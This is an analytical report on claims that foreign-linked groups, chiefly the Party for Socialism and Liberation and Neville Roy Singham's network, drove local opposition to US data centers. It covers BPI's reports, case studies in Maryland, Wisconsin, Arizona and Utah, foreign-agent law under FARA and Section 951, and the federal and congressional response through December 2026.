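Local opposition had blocked or delayed about $64 billion of data center projects by mid-2025, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks it. That was before the CGTN video, the covert posts or CodePink's article, which suggests that the opposition didn't depend on them. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner claims that foreign influence operations "have proven effective." As proof, it cites the tracker's finding that 142 groups in 24 states were organizing against data centers and had blocked about $18 billion of projects, but a count of American groups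 and stalled projects isn't evidence that foreigners influenced any of them.

The timing test doesn't cover undiscovered activity. It also provides weaker evidence against a campaign meant only to make an existing movement grow. In that case, reach matters more than dates, and OpenAI found no sign that the covert posts had spread meaningfully beyond the operators' own accounts.

Advertising in favor of data centers has reached far more people than the foreign-linked posts. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's largest trade group, set up a national advertising campaign called America Connects, with channels for at least eight states. One of its YouTube ads, aimed at Texans, had more than 12 million views by June, according to Heatmap. National opposition to data centers kept rising that summer. The ads may have slowed the rise, but it is hard to believe that a few hundred mostly unread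 posts moved opinion more than ads with millions of views.

### BPI's second report

BPI's second report, *The Singham Ground Game*, published on June 29, 2026, covers organizing rather than online propaganda and examines 21 PSL campaigns in 14 states. BPI credits these campaigns with contributing to 10 moratoria, a permanent ban in Monterey Park, California, and four rejected or withdrawn projects. It lists 14 as successful, five as still active and two as failures.

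BPI says the report's purpose is "not to cast doubt on the earnestness or even the veracity" of opponents' claims, according to Feedbagel's *Foreign-Linked Political Group Campaigns Against American AI Data Centers Across 14 States* (2026). It is concerned that foreign-aligned groups could amplify and redirect authentic local opposition, which could happen even if everything PSL says is true.

BPI's most quoted figure is the $23.6 billion of investment that it says was "delayed, scaled back, or blocked" in campaigns where PSL was "a critical mobilizer." The figure is the sum of the full announced values of five projects.

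| Place | Value | What happened | Other organizers BPI names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeForest, Wisconsin | $12 billion | The village called the project "not feasible" and the developer withdrew | No Data Center in DeForest |
| Prince George's County, Maryland | $5 billion | The county paused permits, then passed a two-year moratorium | None; PSL led |
| Tucson, Arizona | $3.6 billion | The city refused to annex the site, and the project moved outside the city | No Desert Data Center Coalition; Tucson's Democratic Socialists |
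| Chandler, Arizona | $2 billion | The city council rejected a rezoning | None |
| Franklin Township, Indiana | $1 billion | Google withdrew its rezoning request | A residents' group, which led |

BPI calls the total conservative because at least five other stalled or blocked projects had no published value. BPI also left out Kevin O'Leary's planned campus in Utah, worth up to $100 billion, because developers had scaled it back but were still pursuing it. But BPI counts the full value of each of the five projects in the total, however small PSL's part in the campaign, so the total could easily overstate the party's influence.

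News coverage stated the claim more strongly. The Wisconsin radio station WSAU reported that PSL itself "has delayed, blocked, or reduced" the $23.6 billion. It also said the study had uncovered how "foreign governments and companies" were influencing voters and local lawmakers, though PSL is an American party.

### Prince George's County

PSL's strongest claim to have influenced a local decision comes from Prince George's County, next to Washington, DC. Lerner Enterprises planned to build Brightseat Tech Park, a data center campus worth about $5 billion, on the site of the former Landover Mall. According to BPI, PSL's local chapter coached residents to go door to door, collected more than 20,000 signatures on a petition and held rallies that drew hundreds. The county executive, Aisha Braveboy, then ordered a pause in data center permits and called a 2021 law that had streamlined approvals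 "a huge mistake." In July 2026 the county approved a two-year moratorium.

BPI doesn't have to rely on PSL's own account of the campaign, because the Washington public radio station WAMU reported on it between September and December 2025, under a headline saying that "this socialist party is leading the fight." This was about a year before Representative Pat Fallon asked the Justice Department to investigate a campaign against a $5 billion data center in Maryland. PSL ran the petition openly under its own name.

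Twenty thousand signatures is a lot for a zoning dispute, even in a county of nearly a million people. The petition and hundreds of protesters gave officials a good reason to act, so PSL may well have caused the pause or hastened it. But it is much less clear that Prince George's would have kept approving data centers without PSL. Neighboring Montgomery County adopted an 18-month moratorium around the beginning of June 2026, according to Heatmap, and BPI lists no PSL campaign there. This suggests that Prince George's could have adopted a similar policy anyway, with PSL mainly affecting the moratorium's timing and length.

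The petition also doesn't show that China influenced the county. The signers may have objected to a large data center on the mall site for their own reasons, and most of them probably knew little about PSL's leaders. Tracing the campaign to Beijing would require evidence that a Chinese official, or someone acting for one, had a part in PSL's decision to take it up.

### DeForest and Tucson

DeForest accounts for just over half of the $23.6 billion. QTS, a developer backed by the investment firm Blackstone, wanted the village to annex 1,600 acres from the neighboring town of Vienna for a $12 billion campus. On January 27, 2026, after months of opposition, the village declared the project "not feasible," and QTS withdrew.

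PSL's chapter in nearby Madison supported residents who opposed the project, but those residents had their own group, No Data Center in DeForest. BPI also notes that the nonprofit newsroom Wisconsin Watch had investigated the deal's nondisclosure agreements, which would have angered many residents whether or not a socialist party was involved. BPI doesn't identify a meeting, vote or change of mind that depended on PSL. Its evidence therefore doesn't support attributing the full $12 billion to a campaign in which PSL was "a critical mobilizer".

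Elsewhere in Wisconsin, PSL has been more prominent. WORT-FM, a Madison community radio station, described it as leading a march through the state Capitol to demand a statewide moratorium. Madison passed a one-year moratorium, and the surrounding county followed with an 18-month one. The state still has none. PSL's partners in Wisconsin have included the Sierra Club and the climate group 350 Wisconsin, which had their own reasons to oppose data centers.

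In Tucson, PSL worked with the No Desert Data Center Coalition and the local Democratic Socialists against Project Blue, a campus linked to Amazon. According to local coverage quoted by BPI, the groups quickly filled city halls with worried residents. The city council voted 7–0 against annexation in August 2025, two months before the CGTN video, and Amazon withdrew in December.

But the project continued. As BPI acknowledges, its backers moved it to unincorporated Pima County, outside the city's control, after a delay of some months. BPI still counts the full $3.6 billion in its total, though it left out the Utah campus partly because that project was continuing. Leaving out Tucson for the same reason would reduce the total to $20 billion.

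A stricter count would include only the projects where BPI presents PSL as the main organizer, those in Prince George's County and Chandler, which together are worth $7 billion. Even that figure is what developers proposed to spend at those sites, not investment the country lost, because a company that fails in one town can often build in another.

### Taking part and making the difference

BPI started with campaigns that PSL had joined and looked at how they turned out. This can show that the party is active and often on the winning side, but not how often that side would have won without it. PSL won 14 of the 16 campaigns that BPI lists as decided, but opponents of data centers have also done well elsewhere. In 2026, voters favored tighter controls on data centers in 46 of 47 local ballot measures. Ballot measures and council votes aren't directly comparable, but opponents clearly didn't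 need PSL to win.

PSL may also choose fights that are already popular because it is looking for members. When it joins a campaign that hundreds of angry residents have already started, its presence may be a result of the campaign's strength rather than a cause of it. BPI reports that the party's candidate received 167,772 votes in the 2024 presidential election, so its supporters can't account for much of the opposition to data centers.

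Several of BPI's examples look like this. In Franklin Township, a residents' group led the campaign, and at least 17 members of the Indianapolis City-County Council had promised to vote no by the time Google withdrew. In Monterey Park, PSL was one of six partners in a coalition, and about 86 percent of voters approved the ban. In Cleveland, before a planned town hall meeting on the project, the mayor's office denied a permit because the project had failed a zoning review. PSL posted "WE WON" on Instagram the same day. BPI acknowledges in its note on the case that local coverage "did not credit a single group."

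BPI relies on the party's own claims more than its long list of sources suggests. For 10 of the 21 campaigns, BPI's summary names only PSL, BPI or both as having reported the story, although some of those entries also quote or link to local newspapers. An activist group has a reason to exaggerate its part in a victory, because victories attract recruits.

The party's work could also have made a difference in some campaigns. In Charlotte, PSL went door to door, collected signatures against two planned data centers and led a demonstration of about 50 people. The city council then voted 11–0 for a 150-day moratorium. In DeKalb County, Georgia, Capital B News reported that PSL and the group Renew DeKalb knocked on doors and held town halls before the county extended its moratorium. Local officials often hear from very few people about a land use decision, so a group that brings 50 can matter.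 The unanimous votes in Charlotte, Tucson and Chandler make it less likely that PSL changed the result, though the pressure it helped create could be part of why nobody voted the other way.

The wider pattern suggests that PSL was not a major cause of the opposition. Its campaigns were in 14 states, but not in New York or Maine, the two states whose legislatures passed statewide moratoria. Nor were they in Virginia, where support for data centers fell by half, or Missouri, where residents of a conservative county went to court. The 10 moratoria in BPI's report are about 2 percent of the nearly 500 local moratoria and bans in place by October, although PSL may have joined more campaigns after June. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia, estimates that public opposition has stalled or blocked projects worth more than $100 billion.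 If both figures are roughly right, more than three-quarters of that total has no documented connection to PSL.

A better test would compare similar towns facing similar projects, some with an active PSL chapter and some without. If the party made a large difference, the towns with chapters should reject more projects or act sooner. Researchers would also have to account for the possibility that PSL joins fights that opponents are already likely to win, perhaps by looking at towns that had a chapter before a developer arrived. Officials' emails could show whether a petition or protest changed their minds. BPI didn't attempt either test.

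### From PSL to Singham

Even if PSL decided the outcome of every campaign on BPI's list, that wouldn't make Singham responsible for the results. In Garry's List's *Why California Is a Crucial Artery in Beijing's Campaign Against American AI*, BPI calls PSL his "primary political vehicle" and its organizers his "footsoldiers". Those terms imply that he controls the party, but the report shows only overlapping leaders and undisclosed funding. According to Feedbagel, BPI ends by calling for full transparency about who finances the campaigns. That request is reasonable, but by making it BPI acknowledges that it doesn't know.

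BPI didn't show that Singham funds PSL. Paid staff at nonprofits he funds could volunteer for the party, which would be a kind of indirect subsidy, and shared offices or equipment could also help it. These arrangements are worth investigating, but they wouldn't by themselves establish that he chose data centers as a target or told a Maryland chapter which mall site to fight over.

### O'Leary's accusation in Utah

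Kevin O'Leary's dispute in Box Elder County, Utah, shows how a broad claim about foreign influence can lead to accusations against the wrong people. According to *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, O'Leary used a graphic from BPI's first report while arguing for his project. His accusation against two Utah groups, described earlier, led to a Fox News correction and defamation suits. On June 25, he admitted that he had "no evidence" of Chinese funding.

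Four days after that admission, BPI published a second report, with evidence about a different organization. The report says PSL's Salt Lake chapter co-sponsored rallies at the Utah Capitol on May 23 that drew hundreds of people, and that the campaign helped generate more than 3,000 public comments. So a party with ties to Singham's network took part in the opposition, but O'Leary had accused other groups. PSL's involvement doesn't support his claims about them, because groups can oppose the same project without one being a front for another.

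PSL was also only one member of a broad coalition, and the pressure that mattered most may have come from the Republican president of the Utah Senate, who demanded a 75 percent cut. BPI says O'Leary agreed to roughly halve the site, which is a smaller concession than the cut described earlier, to a quarter of its size. The county also passed a moratorium, which BPI counts as a success for PSL's campaign even though the moratorium exempts O'Leary's project.

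The defamation suits concern whether O'Leary's statements about particular people were false and harmful, so a ruling against him wouldn't clear PSL or Singham. He could also win even if the accusations were false, because American defamation law protects some false statements.

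## Foreign-agent law and the government's response

Americans are free to agree with Beijing about data centers and, in most cases, to accept a foreigner's money without telling the government. But if they act on a foreigner's behalf, the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) and a criminal statute known as Section 951 may apply. By early December 2026, there was no sign that prosecutors had charged anyone under either law over the campaign against data centers, although a Manhattan grand jury was reportedly investigating Neville Roy Singham's finances.

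### What the two laws require

FARA is mainly a disclosure law. People who register may keep campaigning, but they have to file public reports on their foreign client, the money involved and the work they do, and label the material they distribute. When Congress passed the law in 1938, it hoped that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter foreign propaganda, according to the law firm Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules*.

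Section 951 requires agents of a foreign government to notify the Attorney General before they act, but it has no public register. Registering under FARA counts as notice, and most cases involve spying, other secret work or buying technology, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026).

| | FARA | Section 951 |
|---|---|---|
| Who the foreigner can be | A government, party, company, nonprofit or person abroad, including some US citizens | A foreign government or official |
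| Relationship | Acting at the foreigner's order or request, or under their direction or control | Agreeing to act under the government's direction or control |
| Activity | Political work, publicity, handling money or lobbying federal officials | Any act in the United States, apart from most legal business deals |
| Duty | Register and file regular public reports | Notify the Attorney General beforehand |
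| State of mind for a crime | A willful violation | No need to know about the duty to notify |
| Longest prison term | 5 years | 10 years |

FARA calls the foreigner a "foreign principal" and defines the term broadly. Both a Swiss foundation and the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) are foreign principals. The statute, which the Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act* reproduces, also covers any person outside the United States except a US citizen who is "domiciled within the United States." A person's domicile is roughly their permanent home, so Singham, an American who lives in Shanghai, is probably a foreign principal if he means to stay there.

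This matters for Cotton's complaint that nobody in "the network" has faced FARA charges. A US group that campaigned at Singham's request might have to register even if all the money he gave it came from selling his company. But it would register as an agent of Singham, not of the CCP, and its registration wouldn't show that Beijing was involved in the work.

Someone can be an agent under FARA without a contract or a salary. Investigators look at emails, payments and reporting lines to find out whether one party is working for another. Closeness alone doesn't prove this. Caplin & Drysdale cite a case about the newspaper *The Irish People* in which a court found that shared staff and facilities and similar views weren't enough. The hardest word to interpret in the definition is "request." A federal appeals court wrote in 1982 that a request under FARA falls somewhere between a command and a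 plea, so lawyers can dispute whether a donor who suggests a topic has made one.

The agent must also do certain kinds of work for the principal. The broadest kind is "political activities," which means trying to influence federal officials or any part of the American public on US domestic or foreign policy, or on the interests of a foreign government or party. Campaigning for the federal moratorium bill clearly qualifies. A campaign against a single county rezoning is less certain to qualify, because the department's regulations describe US policy mostly in terms of the federal government. Prosecutors could instead argue that the group was publishing material or spending money for the principal, which FARA covers separately.

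Several FARA exemptions could matter here. An agent of a private foreigner, such as a foundation, can register as a lobbyist under a different law instead, unless a foreign government is the main beneficiary, but this option isn't open to agents of foreign governments or parties. FARA also exempts private commercial work, genuine scholarship, and activities that don't mainly serve a foreign interest. An environmental group with a Swiss grant would presumably invoke the last of these by arguing that lower electricity bills in Ohio are an American interest. American news organizations are also exempt, but they can lose the exemption if a foreign principal finances them, so an outlet such as BreakThrough News couldn't safely rely on it if Singham counts as a foreign principal.

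The Attorney General can ask a court to order someone to register as a foreign agent without proving that they broke the law willfully. The Justice Department often starts by sending a letter telling the group that it has to register. According to Caplin & Drysdale's *FARA Enforcement Update 2025*, only one such letter, to an affiliate of the broadcaster Al Jazeera, appears to have led to neither a registration nor a lawsuit. If the department believes Singham's groups are foreign agents, sending such a letter would be the simplest way to act against them.

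### One group in three situations

Suppose a nonprofit in Ohio campaigns against data centers and for the federal moratorium bill.

An organization that merely shares Beijing's view has no duty under either law. It may quote *China Daily*, praise Chinese energy policy and attack American chip controls. Even if its articles are indistinguishable from those in Chinese state media, it isn't an agent unless it acts on someone else's behalf.

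Suppose an American in Shanghai pays for the campaign. If he is on a two-year posting and his permanent home is still in Ohio, he isn't a foreign principal, and the group doesn't have to register because of him. If he has settled in Shanghai, he is a foreign principal, but an unconditional gift still wouldn't make the group his agent. If he asked the group to campaign for the bill and it agreed, it would probably have to register and name him, unless an exemption applied. Section 951 wouldn't apply, because he isn't a government or an official.

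FARA also covers people who work for an intermediary whom a foreign principal directs or largely finances. If Beijing were repaying the American in Shanghai, the group could be Beijing's agent under FARA even if it did not know where the money came from. But prosecutors would then struggle to show a willful violation. Under Section 951, they would need to prove that the group had agreed to take direction from a foreign government, either directly or through him.

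Finally, if a Chinese consular officer asked the group to hold a rally at the statehouse and send photographs, and the group agreed, it would probably have to register under FARA and notify the Attorney General before the rally, even if the officer paid nothing and the members already opposed data centers. The rally and the speeches would be legal, but failing to disclose the officer's involvement could be a crime.

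### The tax route

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can act against a charity without showing that it is a foreign agent. A 501(c)(3) has to serve a charitable or educational purpose, and the IRS can revoke its tax exemption if it supports candidates, lobbies too much, serves private interests or engages in substantial illegal activity. Taking foreign money isn't a ground for revocation. House Republicans argue that some of Singham's groups advance CCP propaganda rather than a charitable purpose. The IRS would find that harder to prove than an endorsement of a candidate.

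Revocation is slow. The IRS examines the group's books and proposes a decision, and the group can appeal within the agency and then go to court. A group that loses its exemption can keep operating, but donors can no longer deduct their gifts, and most foundations would hesitate to support it. Revocation would hurt a 501(c)(4) less, because gifts to it aren't deductible anyway.

Politicians have limited power over this process. Federal law makes it a crime for the president, White House staff and most cabinet members, including the Treasury secretary, to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. Members of Congress may ask for an audit, but the IRS doesn't have to open one. Confidentiality rules generally stop the IRS from telling the public whether it has.

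### How the department has used these laws

Cotton's letter and the Bitcoin Policy Institute (BPI) report behind it both treat the lack of FARA charges as a failure of enforcement. Sam Lyman, who wrote the report, blames policy rather than a lack of evidence. President Trump's attorney general, Pamela Bondi, did set such a policy in February 2025, when she told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under both foreign-agent laws to "conduct similar to more traditional espionage," according to Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026). She also disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force. Mondaq's *Is the Bondi Memorandum Dead* quotes her instruction that the FARA unit focus on "civil enforcement, regulatory initiatives, and public guidance." Her memos moved national security resources toward drug cartels and organized crime, according to Jenner & Block's *Bondi DOJ Pivots on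 Approach to National Security Enforcement*.

The policy could explain why nobody in Singham's network faced criminal charges in 2025. It doesn't show that prosecutors had enough evidence to bring them, and it doesn't explain the lack of charges under earlier administrations.

President Trump partly reversed course that September with a memorandum called NSPM-7. According to Caplin & Drysdale, the memorandum again made it a priority to enforce FARA against nonprofit groups and Americans who live abroad or have "close ties to foreign governments." Singham and his groups come very close to fitting that description. A homeland security official told Klippenstein in 2025, well before Cotton wrote his letter, that the government was scrutinizing Singham under the memorandum.

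Prosecutors can win foreign-agent cases when they have direct evidence. In May 2026 a Miami jury convicted David Rivera, a former Republican congressman, in a case about unregistered lobbying for Venezuelan interests. Eileen Wang, a former mayor of Arcadia, California, agreed to plead guilty under Section 951 to acting for officials connected to the Chinese government, according to Holtzman Vogel's *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*. Her case makes it more plausible that Beijing would take an interest in American local government. But she admitted acting under Chinese direction and control, and nobody has published comparable evidence about a campaign against a data center.

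The department also announced in August 2026 that it plans to finish rewriting its FARA regulations and to widen exemptions that corporations and law firms commonly use, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). As the department described them, the wider exemptions would more clearly help businesses than activist groups.

### The appeals ruling

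The recent case closest to what Cotton alleges involved Russia. On August 5, 2026, a federal appeals court in Atlanta upheld the convictions of three members and one former member of the African People's Socialist Party, a small group based in St. Petersburg, Florida. In *United States v. Romain*, Chief Judge William Pryor (2026) described how they had worked with Aleksandr Ionov, an asset of Russia's Federal Security Service who ran a Moscow organization called the Anti-Globalization Movement.

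Ionov paid for the party's chairman, Omali Yeshitela, to visit Russia twice in 2015, and began making requests soon after the first trip. He told one member that he "needed" her to draft a petition to the United Nations accusing the United States of genocide against African people, and later said he wanted it "ASAP." He pledged $12,000 for a four-city protest tour and sent $7,000, and his colleagues asked for links and attendance figures. The party posted a statement supporting Russia's Olympic team at his organization's request. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, he asked for public support and for protests outside the offices of Meta, Facebook's parent company. The party did both, and Ionov kept his security service contacts informed.

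A jury acquitted the three party members of acting as unregistered Russian agents but convicted all four defendants of conspiring to do so. The trial judge sentenced them to probation instead of prison, with five years for Augustus Romain, the former member, and three for each of the others. The verdicts don't necessarily conflict, because people can be guilty of conspiracy for agreeing to commit a crime even if the crime never happens.

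Pryor wrote that a person violates Section 951 by acting under the direction or control of a foreign government or official without first notifying the Attorney General. The defendants said they were allies of Russia who had held the same opinions before they met Ionov. Pryor answered that Congress wrote "direction or control," so direction must mean something less than control. Using dictionaries, he read it as "guidance" and found that a jury could reasonably conclude that the defendants had agreed to follow Ionov's guidance. He treated their shared ideology as a motive for joining the conspiracy rather than a defense.

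This reading could worry activists with foreign friends, since "guidance" is a vague word. But the court was reviewing a conviction, so it had to view the evidence in the prosecution's favor and ask only whether a reasonable jury could have convicted. The jury had seen evidence that the party carried out specific requests over several years. There was also evidence that a Russian security officer supplied the money and that Yeshitela knew the Russian government was involved. He had told members that Ionov's organization was an "instrument of Russian government" and that "this does not disturb us."

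The defendants also argued that the government was punishing political speech. Their lawyers had asked for a landmark free-speech ruling, and Yeshitela told supporters outside the court that "when they attack speech, it's an attack on everybody," according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Political activists seek landmark free speech ruling in novel case* (2026).

Pryor accepted that the case involved speech, including articles, videos and protests. Courts generally review a law more strictly if it targets what people say. Pryor found that Section 951 doesn't, because it applies to anything an agent does for any foreign government. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, a middle level of review. A law passes that test if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. The government has an interest in knowing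 who is working for foreign governments, Pryor wrote, and a notice requirement is a narrow way to find out. Someone who has notified the Attorney General may say anything on any topic.

His reasoning is persuasive about people who really are agents, but less reassuring to people who aren't sure whether they are. Prosecutors in his court's jurisdiction also don't have to prove that a defendant knew about the duty to notify, so an activist could break the law without having heard of it.

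The decision binds federal courts in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, but the grand jury investigating Singham is in New York. Judges there may read "direction" more narrowly than Pryor did, because the 2026 opinion he cited on its meaning was a dissent in the appeals court that covers New York.

*US court upholds 'Foreign Agents Registration' law conviction* (2026), an article in the socialist newsweekly The Militant, called the ruling "a blow to constitutional rights." It treats the case as a FARA prosecution, and Caplin & Drysdale note that people often confuse Section 951 with FARA. The difference matters here because FARA requires willfulness and covers private foreigners as well as governments.

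### From the June letters to a grand jury

In a June 4 letter, Brett Guthrie and other Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked FBI Director Kash Patel and the White House for a briefing on foreign campaigns to block data centers. They wanted the administration to treat any such effort with "a great deal of seriousness," Klippenstein reported. A briefing could have given them classified information that they couldn't publish. Six days after the letter, Cotton asked Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche for a full investigation.

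On June 29 Fox News reported that a federal grand jury in Manhattan was investigating Singham for alleged financial crimes and had issued subpoenas. Citing unnamed sources, Nomani wrote that Jay Clayton, then the US attorney there, had opened the case, that Blanche had authorized it, and that Singham's wife, Jodie Evans, was also a target. The same day, Crozier (2026), in *China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation*, also reported the grand jury investigation, citing his own source.

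Lynch and Jacobs of CBS News reported on July 16 that the investigation began with possible FARA violations and grew into a criminal tax case. They reported that prosecutors wanted to know whether money had moved unlawfully through nonprofits that Singham controls, and whether he had lied on their Form 990s, the annual returns that tax-exempt groups file. The investigation very probably exists, because several news organizations with their own sources have now reported it, though the Justice Department doesn't normally confirm investigations.

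The case does not appear to be a response to Cotton, although it became public 19 days after his letter and Blanche was involved in both. Fox linked it to a wider crackdown on financial crime among nonprofits, and the government was already interested in Singham in 2025. The crimes under investigation also have little to do with data centers. Filing a false tax return is a crime whatever the money pays for, so prosecutors could convict Singham without showing that Beijing sent him money or that he ever mentioned data centers.

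Singham's control of the groups may be the hardest part of the tax case to prove. An officer of the nonprofit signs the return, and Singham has generally not been an officer and has denied controlling the groups. Prosecutors would probably have to show that he was responsible for the false statements, perhaps with internal messages. If those messages also showed him giving the groups political instructions, they could support a FARA case.

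On July 21, Jason Smith, chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee, subpoenaed the People's Forum for its contracts and messages with foreign entities, its records of donors and grants, and its correspondence with Singham. Smith said the documents would help show how the CCP had exploited American tax law. Sundaram (2026), in *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena*, reported that Manolo De Los Santos, the group's director, called the subpoena part of a "wholesale political attack on free speech." The group has led protests against immigration enforcement and the war in Gaza, so the committee had reasons unrelated to data centers to be interested in it. BreakThrough News and Tricontinental also received subpoenas that month, according to The Militant.

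On the same day, Representative Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, and colleagues sent the Justice Department a *Letter to DOJ re AI Foreign Influence* (2026). They asked it to investigate any foreign-linked group that was breaking disclosure rules and to tell Congress whether groups were properly disclosing money from adversarial governments "in connection with AI-related advocacy efforts." Their request is more workable than Cotton's because it concerns compliance with particular laws, but it is still very broad. The letter's footnotes cite familiar material, including Caitlin Sutherland's testimony about European donors.

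### Trump's posts and the September notice

By September President Trump had adopted the accusation. On September 14 he posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and that "the only one that is happy about it is China." He told "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. In another post he called people who say data centers are bad for a neighborhood "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause," and in a third he attributed the outcry to America's lead over other countries. Later that week, according to Klippenstein, Trump warned that the existing criminal and civil justice system could deal with "BAD" actors in AI.

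Trump offered no evidence in the posts Klippenstein quotes, and he went well beyond Cotton, who conceded that residents had valid concerns. The posts have no legal force. They could make a prosecution harder, because defendants could cite them as evidence that the government singled them out for their opinions. Courts rarely accept that defense, but few defendants have had a president's posts to support it.

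On September 16 the Justice Department reminded the public of the penalties for failing to register as a foreign agent. In the passage that Wiley quotes, the department said that disclosure helps stop foreign governments from using "covert funding, or other deceptive activities to illegally influence public debate." It warned that both citizens and foreigners could face prosecution. Wiley's lawyers thought the notice might signal more enforcement. *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (Aaron and Hickey 2026) is a podcast about the notice, which the legal website Just Security described as "unusual."

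Critics disagree about whom the department had in mind. Klippenstein infers from Trump's posts two days earlier that it meant opponents of AI. But Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026) treats the notice as a threat to protests against the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba. The activists called it "a transparent attempt to criminalize and chill political dissent." Neither reading is secure, since Klippenstein concedes that the notice identifies no particular protests, and the critics may have seen their own causes in a general warning.

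Klippenstein also makes the notice sound broader than the law. He writes that it told anyone furthering a foreign power's goals in public, even at a demonstration, to notify the government. Neither FARA nor Section 951 imposes that duty on someone who isn't an agent, and the passage Wiley quotes applies it to a person who "acts in the United States as an agent." According to Wiley, the department also acknowledged First Amendment protections. The department's statement of the law is accurate, but it may not reassure a protester who has read the president's posts and doesn't know the legal definition of an agent.

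Fear of prosecution can deter people who don't need to register. A church or hiking club that signed the coalition letter can't easily afford a lawyer to tell it whether a foreign speaker or an overseas grant creates a problem, so it may stay out of the next campaign. A small group that did register and had to label its leaflets as the work of a foreign agent would lose many of its neighbors' trust, even if every figure in the leaflets was correct. The department could reduce these fears considerably by publishing examples of what a protest group may do without registering.

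On September 23 Smith and John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on the CCP, made their own request to the Treasury and the IRS. The tax route suits members of Congress who doubt that prosecutors can prove foreign direction. But it leaves the decision to the IRS, which has to follow its own slow procedures, and the public would learn little from a loss of tax exemption about who is behind the opposition to data centers.

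### The position in December 2026

The Department of Justice has continued to bring foreign-agent cases, but the latest ones are very different from zoning disputes. In November a grand jury indicted Igor D'iu, a Russian accused of conducting surveillance and gathering information in a scheme aimed at a Silicon Valley technology and defense company, according to the department's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026). On December 1 another grand jury charged a Chinese citizen, whom border officers had encountered at Detroit's airport in September, with acting as an unregistered foreign agent and lying to federal agents. The summary in the department's *Chinese 'Businesswoman' Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026) doesn't mention data centers.

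Prosecutors had filed no charges against Singham by late October, and there seem to have been no reports of charges since. There is also no public sign that any group in his network has registered under FARA or lost its tax exemption, or that the department has replied to Cotton. On December 3, Representative Pat Fallon asked the department to investigate the Maryland campaign, much the same request Cotton had made six months earlier.

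The silence is weak evidence either way, because grand juries work in secret and investigations of complicated nonprofit finances often take years. It is unclear whether or when charges will come. Outsiders can most easily watch for a FARA registration or a revoked exemption, since both would be public.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which will weaken the congressional inquiries much more than the criminal one. Cotton, Guthrie, Smith and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships and the power to call hearings and issue subpoenas. House subpoenas expire at the end of each Congress, so unless the People's Forum hands over its records by early January, a Democratic chair would have to issue a new subpoena to get them. Smith will also lose the access to confidential tax returns that the law gives the chairman of Ways and Means. The select committee on the CCP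 will continue only if the new House renews it.

Democrats won't necessarily drop the subject. Mark Warner of Virginia, the obvious candidate to replace Cotton as chairman of the Intelligence Committee, opposes the moratorium bill and has taken foreign influence operations seriously for years. Under him, the committee might focus more on fake accounts than on Singham's tax returns. Other Democrats could use their new powers to ask why the Justice Department issued its September notice and whether anyone in the White House requested it.

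Republicans in the minority can still write to the Justice Department, as Fallon did. The grand jury investigation doesn't depend on Congress and will continue for as long as prosecutors, who answer to the president, want it to.
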